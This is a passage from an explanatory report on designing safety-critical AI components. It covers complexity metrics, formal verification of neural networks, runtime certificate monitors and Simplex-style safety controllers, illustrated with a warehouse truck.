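Code measures also leave out prompts, the written instructions that shape much of the behaviour of applications built around large language models. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 measures with the amount of maintenance that 118 components from 18 open-source projects had needed. Only ten measures remained significant after controlling for code size. Cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of only 0.06. The two best measures were the number of memory stores a component manages, at 0.40, and the number of places where it calls the language model, at 0.38. Both also worked on 20 components from six other projects. The proportion of a prompt's instructions that include a condition, such as "if" or "when", had a correlation of 0.27.

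These correlations are modest, and maintenance is not the same as failure in use. Still, they suggest that a designer who wants a simpler language-model component should reduce the number of different things it manages, not just shorten its code.

The total amount of code matters even though code size is a poor predictor of which modules will be faulty. NASA's *Study on Flight Software Complexity* (2009) reports that an exceptionally good development process can reduce defects to about 1 per 10,000 lines, which still leaves 100 in a million lines. At that rate, the 500,000 lines of Darlington's control software would have 50 defects, and the 30,000 to 40,000 lines of its shutdown software would have three or four. These counts don't give the failure rate of either system, since some defects cause failures far more often than others, but engineers are much more likely to find all of four defects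 than all of fifty.

### Counting the ways an error can spread

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know when an aircraft's electronics become too complex for anyone to show that they are safe. In *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017) first tried measures of size, including lines of code, but could not find a clear link to safety. They then decided to count the ways an error in one component can spread to another, because a reviewer has to check a separate safety argument for each.

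An analyst can count the ways an error could spread through a system by multiplying, for each component's output, the number of kinds of failure that can pass through it by the number of components that receive it. The analyst then adds up the results across all outputs, components and operating modes. Suppose the truck's detector can either miss a person or report one who isn't there, and sends its output to the brakes, the route planner and a warning light. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 ways for an error to spread. If the designer adds a second, slow mode for crowded aisles, the number doubles to 12, even though the detector has not changed.

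The researchers estimated that six reviewers working for eight years, roughly the effort that the Boeing 787's avionics required, could check between 6,400 and 21,000 of these paths. They had to guess how long each check takes, and they warn readers to treat the limits with great caution. The number of paths measures the work needed to review a system, not how often it fails. It is most useful for comparing two designs for the same task, and it includes the connections between components that a count of lines leaves out.

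### Complexity that moves somewhere else

A common objection to simplifying components is that the complexity may only move into the interactions between them, as Wassyng and colleagues warn. Complexity can also move from software to people. NASA found that projects often left out a function, or left a defect unrepaired, because operators could work around it. This replaces a one-time programming cost with a continuing one, and the risk of operator error increases as the workarounds accumulate. If the truck's designer removes the software for driving around fallen boxes, somebody has to walk into an aisle full of moving trucks to clear them.

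Wassyng and colleagues deal with complex interactions by separating the safety function completely, as at Darlington, but they concede that this may not be possible in systems that reconfigure themselves while running. For spacecraft, NASA's study instead recommends ending the traditional separation of fault-protection software from normal control software. It describes fault-protection software as among the most difficult to specify, design and test. According to the study, engineers often oversimplify the design of the normal functions and then add fault protection on top, which produces a brittle system with many patches. The recommendations probably differ because the two tasks differ. A reactor's shutdown system only has to bring the reactor to a safe state, whereas a spacecraft's fault protection may have to coordinate several functions with limited resources so that the mission can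 continue. Separation suits a warehouse truck better because the truck can stop.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even carefully run systems will almost inevitably have serious accidents if their parts can interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A safeguard adds parts and interactions, so it can itself contribute to an accident. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel.

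In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply Perrow's argument to AI. They expect AI systems to become more tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, and they consider a major accident only a matter of time.

Perrow's argument shows that a safeguard can cause accidents, but not that a particular safeguard causes more than it prevents. A designer has to estimate both. Suppose a second sensor on each truck would catch nine out of ten of the people the network misses, but would make the fleet brake hard for no reason twenty times a day. If 1 in 1,000 of these stops throws a load off a truck, the sensor prevents almost one failure to stop each day and causes a falling load every fifty days. The sensor is probably worth adding, but a requirement that covers only failures to stop for people would leave out the falling loads.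 The designer would also have to make sure that the trucks behind could stop in time.

Surfing Complexity's blog post *Dijkstra never took a biology course* (2025) accepts that complexity added for reliability creates new ways to fail, but calls the pursuit of reliability through simplicity a mirage. Its main example is living organisms, which are extraordinarily complex yet can heal themselves and survive many kinds of damage. This is a fair reply to the claim that only simple things can be reliable, but it is less helpful to the designer of a safety-critical system. Evolution produced these organisms through the deaths of countless less successful ones, whereas a designer has to give good reasons for expecting the system to be safe before anyone depends on it.

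### Minimising dangerous reasoning

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, want to minimise dangerous cognition rather than the number of parts. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers the first sufficiently advanced AI, in a situation where making it slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous. He argues that its builders should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world. He thinks this is the plan that requires the least dangerous cognition from the AI, which may not be the one with the fewest physical actions that look risky.

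He gives the example of an AI that searches every domain it knows about for ways to achieve a goal. If the AI sometimes needs to do this, he would limit its routine operations to searches within a single domain. The broader searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results before the AI continued.

Such an AI could easily have more parts than one that always searches everywhere, since it needs boundaries between domains and a way to ask for permission. The principle is therefore closer to the reasoning behind Darlington's shutdown systems, where engineers gave the critical part a smaller task, than to a preference for simple components as such. But it is harder to apply, because engineers can count lines of code or the ways an error can spread, while there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a type of reasoning is.

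## Choosing between small, readable models and large neural networks

When a component has to learn its task from data, its designer must choose what kind of model to train. Some models, such as rule lists and decision trees, can be short enough for an engineer to read. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, and a decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Neural networks range from a few hundred parameters to many billions, and even a small one is hard to read because a single parameter rarely has a meaning of its own.

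### What an engineer can read, test and prove

| Model | Reading | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list with ten rules | An engineer can read all of it | Testers can write cases for every rule | Checking the rules one by one is usually enough |
| Decision tree | Each path is readable, but a tree with thousands of paths is not readable as a whole | Testers can write cases for every path | A program can check every path separately |
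| Small network, with thousands of parameters | Not readable, though its inputs may have clear meanings | If it has few inputs, testers can cover their range densely | Often possible, if engineers can write the property as a formula |
| Large network, with millions of parameters or more | Not readable | Testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs | Mostly limited to small changes around chosen inputs |

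A readable model needs as many failure-free tests as an opaque one to support the same statistical claim, but engineers can find some of its faults by reading it, before any test or accident reveals them. Suppose nearly everyone in the truck's training pictures wears an orange vest. A network may come to rely on the colour, and nobody will notice until a truck encounters someone without a vest. If a rule list relied on the colour too, an engineer reading it would find the word "orange" in the rules.

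### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should use readable models from the start instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Wherever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong, and nobody may know which cases those are. If they always agreed, the designer could use the simpler model instead of the opaque one.

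Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tabular data, in which every column has a meaning, such as a person's age or blood pressure. In the best-known example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was tested on records from a Florida county. It predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Such results are to be expected when data are noisy, because many different models then predict about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple.

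*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It uses this term both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. In one of its examples, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a model that an outside company kept secret, during the 2018 California wildfires. A designer can avoid secrecy by building the model or insisting on access to it, but neither makes a large network readable.

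The evidence from tabular data supports simple safety-critical components less strongly than it may seem to. COMPAS and the three rules were both wrong about a third of the time, because nobody can predict arrests well from such records. A picture of a warehouse aisle, by contrast, nearly always shows whether someone is standing there, so a better model can reduce errors much further. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also fail at very different rates. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time fails ten times as often as one that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

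*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also points out that in a high-stakes decision even one false negative may be too many. Engineers therefore have good reason to want a model they can check, but equally good reason to reject a readable model that misses more people than a neural network would.

### Pictures and sentences

Rules work well on tables because somebody has already chosen meaningful columns, but individual pixels have no such meaning. If a person takes half a step to the left, the brightness of thousands of pixels changes, even though the picture still shows a person. A readable rule for finding people would have to refer to features such as heads and shoulders, and another program, in practice usually a neural network, would have to find those features in the picture.

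Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. Some readable vision models compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored pictures. An engineer can then see, for example, that the model reported a person because one patch resembled a stored shoulder. This makes the last step of the decision readable, but the engineer still has to trust a neural network to judge which patches resemble each other.

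Language raises the same difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. One task involves filters for chatbots, such as one that recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A network with only about 4,000 parameters then classifies the sentence from 30 numbers. Engineers can prove a good deal about the small network, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces its inputs.

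The truck's designer can divide the work in a similar way. A large network locates people, and a short rule applies the brakes if anyone is within stopping distance. An engineer can read and test the rule completely. The network still misses 1 in 1,000 people, but there is no second learned component to add failures of its own.

### Whether larger networks resist small changes better

A change in input that a person would hardly notice can change a neural network's answer. An attacker can make such a change deliberately, but dust or a flickering lamp may also cause one by accident. A theorem suggests that small networks can be more sensitive to these changes than large ones, even though they have less capacity for odd behaviour.

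Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers. According to classical theory, fitting the examples takes only about n parameters. They prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, or nd. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives the bound, which holds up to a constant factor c:

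L ≥ c × √(nd/p)

Suppose the truck's designer has 100,000 training pictures of 100 by 100 grey pixels. Then n is 100,000, d is 10,000 and nd is one billion. With a billion parameters, the square root is 1. With 10 million, it is 10. To fit all the pictures, the smaller network must therefore react somewhere at least ten times as steeply as the bound requires of the larger one.

The theorem has several assumptions:

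- The labels contain some random error, and the model fits them more closely than that error would justify. In effect, it memorises some of the noise.
- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Data from a bell curve in many dimensions have this property.

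Meeting the bound is necessary for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee one. Depending on how its developers train it, a network with a billion parameters may still change its output sharply when its input changes slightly. The theorem also doesn't apply to a small network that ignores the noise in its labels, which is often what a designer wants. It covers only small changes in the input numbers, so it gives no assurance about how a network will handle crouching people, whose pictures differ from those of standing people in thousands of pixels.

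The number of parameters needed depends heavily on what is assumed about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* shows that for data in general, on the order of n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension of the theorem to the error measures commonly used in classification. It also cites a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for data known only to stay within a bounded range. For the truck's pictures, n^(1/d) is about 1.001, so this bound hardly restricts a small network. Nobody can say how many parameters the truck needs without knowing how warehouse pictures are distributed.

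Experiments don't settle the matter either. Ladner and colleagues include results for pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard network and a wider version that developers had trained in the same way to resist small changes to an image. The researcher who supplied them used α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition. For each of 10,000 test pictures, the program had up to 1,000 seconds to prove that no permitted change could make the network's answer wrong.

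| Permitted change in each pixel value, out of 255 | Network | Correct without changes | Proved correct under all permitted changes | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller change, the wide network was more accurate, but the program could prove less about it. If every picture on which the program ran out of time would have passed, the totals would be 72.6 percent for the standard network and 74.6 percent for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be steadier, but a designer who needs a proof should prefer the standard one. For the larger change, width made little difference. The tests used small photographs in ten classes and networks of one basic design, so the results may not hold for a person detector.

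### Proving a property of a network with two units

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component has a stated property for all inputs in a stated range. Neural networks are difficult to verify mainly because of the activation functions that follow each step of multiplication and addition. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

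Consider a toy network for the truck. Its input x is a person's sideways position in metres, negative to the left of the truck's centre line and positive to the right. It has two ReLU units:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

The output, y = a + b, is the network's estimate of the person's distance from the centre line. Suppose the truck ignores anyone whose estimated distance is more than 1.5 metres. To prove that it never ignores a person within one metre of the line, the engineer must show that y never exceeds 1.5 for anyone that close.

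1. **Bound the input.** The property concerns every x from −1 to 1.
2. **Propagate the bounds.** Both a and b must lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This does not prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because it allows for a and b both being 1, which can never happen.
3. **Split into cases.** If x is zero or more, b is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1.
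4. **Draw the conclusion.** In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds for every position in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test.

If the truck ignored everyone whose estimated distance was above 0.8 metres, the engineer could find the problem using the same split. When x is positive, y equals x, so a person at 0.9 metres is a counterexample. The engineer can enter 0.9 into the network and confirm the failure.

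Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. Over the range from −1 to 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the engineer adds the two bounds, x cancels out, so y is at most 1. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs in 2026 propagate sloping bounds like these on graphics processors and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

### Why the number of cases can explode

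Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so two units allow four combinations. In the toy network, two of these are possible only at x = 0, which leaves two to examine. Each additional unit can double the number, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this exponential growth limits general-purpose solvers, which search for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

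A program can often avoid most of the splits. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive, the unit passes it on unchanged and doesn't need to be split. The program Reluplex temporarily lets values break the ReLU rule and then tries to repair them. It splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues, who wrote Reluplex, found that splitting about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others. For a network with 300 units, that leaves at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, which a computer can get through.

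### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system originally looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

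The networks are far smaller than the table, but harder to check. A program can check every entry in the table, but a network also gives an answer for every input combination between those entries. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed and all were representative of real flights, they would support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 500,000 encounters. They also couldn't rule out faults in a region of inputs that no encounter reached.

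Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two require that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks concerned, taking about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property of a single network, that it never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

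Reluplex found that 35 networks violated the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement.

Verification has since become much faster. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties and 45 networks, making 186 tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three programs solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 tasks. Part of the gain is due to better computers rather than better methods.

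### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of tasks in the main track. In 2026, 13 programs took part, and the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 tasks in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these tasks (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection of its results shows how much the outcome depends on the task.

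| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Objects in a room, with a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
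| Photographs, large VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a proof will succeed. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, use more complicated operations than ReLU, and these are harder to bound. The size of the permitted change to the input also matters, and some of the VGG-16 tasks allowed only one pixel to change.

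The traffic-sign networks show that simpler arithmetic does not necessarily make a network more stable. Almost all of their parameters can only be +1 or −1, so they need little storage and computation. Across 45 tasks, no program proved any of these networks resistant to the permitted changes, and α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

These shares don't estimate how reliable neural networks are in general, because the people who propose the tasks choose which to include. For the vision transformers and the photographs in 100 classes, they removed pictures that a basic method could already verify. For the transformers, they also removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample. The largest network in the competition is also far smaller than a modern language model with billions of parameters.

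### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that engineers have written down. For ACAS Xu, they could write the property as a formula because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has such a formula for pictures of people, so engineers usually prove instead that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of one that a person has labelled.

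The competition task closest to the truck's uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still contain the right object, with enough confidence, after any permitted change to the picture. Such a proof shows that small disturbances won't undo a correct detection, but it doesn't help if the detector misses a crouching worker in the original picture.

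The permitted changes can also be very small compared with what happens in use. In the moving-camera task, the camera shifts by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A truck that travels at two metres per second and takes 30 pictures a second moves nearly seven centimetres between pictures, more than 6,000 times as far. Proofs around individual pictures would leave almost all of the truck's journey uncovered.

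Some researchers cover larger changes with a second network that generates pictures. One competition task joins such a generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The engineer specifies a range of distances and four numbers that control the surroundings, and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for every picture the generator can produce from them. This property is much closer to what a designer wants, but it requires a generator that covers the relevant conditions, because the proof doesn't apply to a dusty aisle if the generator never produces one.

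A proof about the network also covers only what the network does with its inputs, not whether those inputs are accurate. If a cracked lens hides half the aisle, the truck can drive into someone even though the network satisfies its proved property. If a sensor reports the wrong distance to another aircraft, an ACAS Xu network gives the proved advice for the wrong situation.

The arithmetic can differ as well. Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but a real chip rounds them and may add them in a different order from the verifier. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex for speed and acknowledge that it could not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers check every claimed counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. An engineer can reduce the problem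 by proving the property with a margin. In the toy network, the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so rounding errors in the last few digits could not push it past the limit.

Finally, the verifier is itself a complex program that may have bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. Some were invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, but a false proof is much more dangerous. It is also harder to catch, because the organisers usually discover it only when another program finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Either ACT's method is unusually good on these networks or some of its proofs are wrong. The organisers had little chance of finding out which, because the task's designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples.

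Simple verifiers can still make mistakes. SuperSimple, which is deliberately minimal, gave 14 wrong answers and solved fewer than half of the tasks. Vibecheck combines many techniques, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. It came second, solving 3,108 tasks with no known wrong answers. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output their proofs in a form that others can check. A designer would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

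### Checking a certificate during operation

Engineers use a certificate to show that a moving system will stay safe over time, which proofs about single answers don't show. A certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) give the conditions for one common type in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system's movement must never take B from zero to below zero. A system that meets these conditions can't reach an unsafe state.

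For a truck approaching a person who stands still, a simple certificate is

B = s − v²/(2a)

where s is the distance to the person, v the truck's speed and a its braking deceleration. The second term is the braking distance. At two metres per second, with a deceleration of one metre per second squared, it is two metres, so B reaches zero when the person is two metres away. If the truck brakes at that moment, the distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, and B stays at zero until the truck stops.

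An engineer can check this certificate with school algebra. For more complicated systems, developers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, and then somebody has to verify the network. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for one satellite approaching another, a system whose state consists of six numbers for position and velocity. An existing verifier took 50 seconds to check a certificate with two layers of 8 units and 253 seconds to check one with four such layers. It had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 units after two hours.

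One proposal is to check the certificate while the system runs. At each step, a monitor calculates every state the system could soon reach and verifies the certificate only for those states. This can greatly reduce the computation. With ten grid points along each of six dimensions, checking all states means covering a million points, while checking along a single path may need only about ten. If the monitor finds a violation, it triggers a fail-safe response, such as handing control to a verified backup controller.

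To warn in time, the monitor has to finish each check before the next observation and look ahead by the time needed to reach a safe state plus two observation intervals. For a truck that takes two seconds to stop and observes its surroundings every tenth of a second, the monitor would have to look 2.2 seconds ahead.

In the satellite experiment, the monitor had 100 milliseconds for each step and took less than 16 on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. For one certificate known to be invalid, with sixteen layers of 16 units, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A designer should have the monitor look no further ahead than the system needs, because it may stop the system for a violation in a state the system would never have reached. The guarantee also requires every check to finish in time,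 which an average does not show. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe region, where a warning may also come too late.

The monitor needs a correct model of how the system moves and a correct measurement of its state. If the truck's detector misses a person two metres ahead and reports the nearest obstacle at ten metres, the monitor calculates B as eight metres and gives no warning.

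## Putting a simple safety controller around a complex AI component

When a monitor finds that a neural network is steering a machine into danger, the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They now also use it to contain neural networks.

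### The parts of a Simplex design

A Simplex design has a complex controller, a safe controller and a monitor that switches control between them. The complex controller normally runs the system. The safe controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. On the truck, the complex controller is the neural network and the software that steers around boxes and people, and the safe controller only applies the brakes.

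The monitor's decision depends on the recoverable set, all the states from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. For a vehicle whose safe controller brakes as hard as possible, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same condition as the truck's certificate. The braking distance, v²/(2a), must be shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

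This works even if the complex controller is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The network outputs a proposed action, which the monitor either passes to the motors or blocks. If the warehouse team retrains its network, the proof about the brakes still holds, and the team only has to check that the new network doesn't trigger the brakes too often.

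### When the truck has to switch

The monitor must switch to the safety controller as soon as the proposed command could take the truck out of the recoverable set within one decision period. If it waited until the truck reached the edge of the set, one bad command could carry the truck over the edge before the next check. Phan and colleagues list three ways to determine when to switch. Engineers can shrink the set in advance by the furthest the system can move in one period, or the monitor can either simulate the next period or calculate every state the system could reach by the end of it.

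Suppose the truck drives at its top speed of 4 metres per second. Its brakes take 0.25 seconds to respond, and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds.

| | Dry floor, braking at 2 m/s² | Oily floor, braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance, v²/(2a) | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Distance covered before the brakes respond | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Distance covered in one decision period | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
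| Monitor must switch at | 5.4 m | 9.4 m |

If the monitor can't detect whether the floor is oily, it has to switch at 9.4 metres everywhere. On a dry floor, the truck will then brake for every box between 5.4 and 9.4 metres ahead, even though the network still had time to steer around it. Alternatively, the designer can keep the switching distance at 5.4 metres and lower the top speed to just under 3 metres per second, so that the truck can stop in that distance even on oil. A trip of 100 metres then takes 34 seconds instead of 25. An oil sensor would avoid both the unnecessary braking and the lower speed, but the truck's safety would depend on the sensor.

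The rule also assumes that the truck starts in the recoverable set. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 3 metres ahead of a truck moving at 4 metres per second, the truck is immediately outside the set, and no switching rule can help. Even on a dry floor, the truck could stop in time only if it passed the ends of shelves at 2.8 metres per second or less.

### After the switch

In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The truck would wait until a person had checked the aisle and restarted it. This design is easy to verify, and somebody looks into every intervention, but a single false alarm interrupts the job.

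Neural Simplex, the variant that Phan and colleagues propose, returns control to the network after the safety controller has taken over. Doing so as soon as the system re-entered the recoverable set could cause repeated switching, so the condition for returning control is stricter. The monitor can simulate the next several steps under the network and return control only if they would not trigger another switch. It can also wait until the system is a fixed distance inside the set's boundary. The choice of condition affects performance but not safety, because the rule for taking control away from the network still applies.

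Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the safe controller is controlling the machine. The network continues to output commands, which don't reach the machine, and it receives a large penalty for any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set.

A designer can also provide several safe controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with two safe controllers that had to stay within one metre of its path. One controller drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from more positions, while the other drove at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovered sooner. The monitor let the complex controller keep driving as long as either safe controller could still recover.

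They simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement, with a fault that reversed the complex controller's steering. When the monitor intervened, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path with both safe controllers available, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower one and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. Having both therefore gave the complex controller slightly more freedom, but engineers had to verify a second controller, which took about 100 minutes of computation on a laptop, and make sure that switching between the two was safe.

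### Correcting single commands

A safety filter, or shield, changes or rejects individual commands instead of replacing the complex controller. If the truck's network commands 4 metres per second where only 3 is safe, the filter reduces the speed to 3 and the network continues to steer. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a filter for local violations with a switch for more serious ones.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, but they reviewed the alternatives without testing them. A filter typically calculates the smallest change that makes a command safe. For some systems this calculation may not finish in time, and conflicting limits can leave it without a solution. Near the boundary, a filter may also turn on and off rapidly, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the motors.

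Blending, which mixes the commands of both controllers in varying proportions, gives smoother movement but is harder to prove safe. If the network steers left around a pallet and the safe controller steers right, the average of their commands leads straight into the pallet.

Filters can also interfere with training, because a network that trains behind a filter may never learn to work safely without it. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole in simulation. Some learned from the safe commands that the filter used to replace their unrecoverable ones, while others received a penalty for the unrecoverable commands. After a million training steps, the researchers tested every network from the same 1,000 starting positions. The networks that had learned from replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every test, and the penalised networks never did.

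### Tests on real robots

Nesti and colleagues built a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. The rover's safe controller used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. As the rover got closer to an obstacle, the controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and then stopped it. After a stop, a person had to give permission before the network could drive again.

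The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safe controller ordered a stop within one lidar cycle of 0.1 seconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The safe controller slowed the rover several times but never had to stop it, and the rover still finished the course. These are example runs and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

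The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front. Larger ones would have caused many false stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network normally drove at no more than 1 metre per second.

The rover's safety software was also more complex than its braking rule. Nesti and colleagues ran the safe controller and the network in separate virtual machines on one chip to protect the controller from faults and attacks. The safe controller still needed two processor cores, the Linux operating system and ROS 2, a large software framework for robots. The researchers saw unexpected behaviour, which they think came from the framework's complex code. The designer of a safe controller therefore has to trust all the hardware and software it runs on, even though the controller itself may consist of a few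 comparisons.

Jäger and colleagues tested how far ahead the monitor has to look. In a simulation that used the same equations as their safety calculation, looking one decision period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the real robot. The table shows the largest distance from a circular path in any of their tests, where the limit was 1 metre.

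| Look-ahead, in decision periods | More realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The rule of one decision period holds only if the engineers' model of the machine is correct, and their model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With ten periods, the robot never broke the limit in 86 interventions with a single safe controller, but broke it three times in 43 interventions with the pair. With fifteen periods, it stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions. Even if those 70 were a fair sample of real use, they would support only the claim that at most about 4 percent of interventions fail.

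Looking further ahead also makes the monitor intervene earlier. If the truck's monitor looked fifteen periods ahead instead of one, it would have to switch at 11 metres instead of 5.4 on a dry floor.

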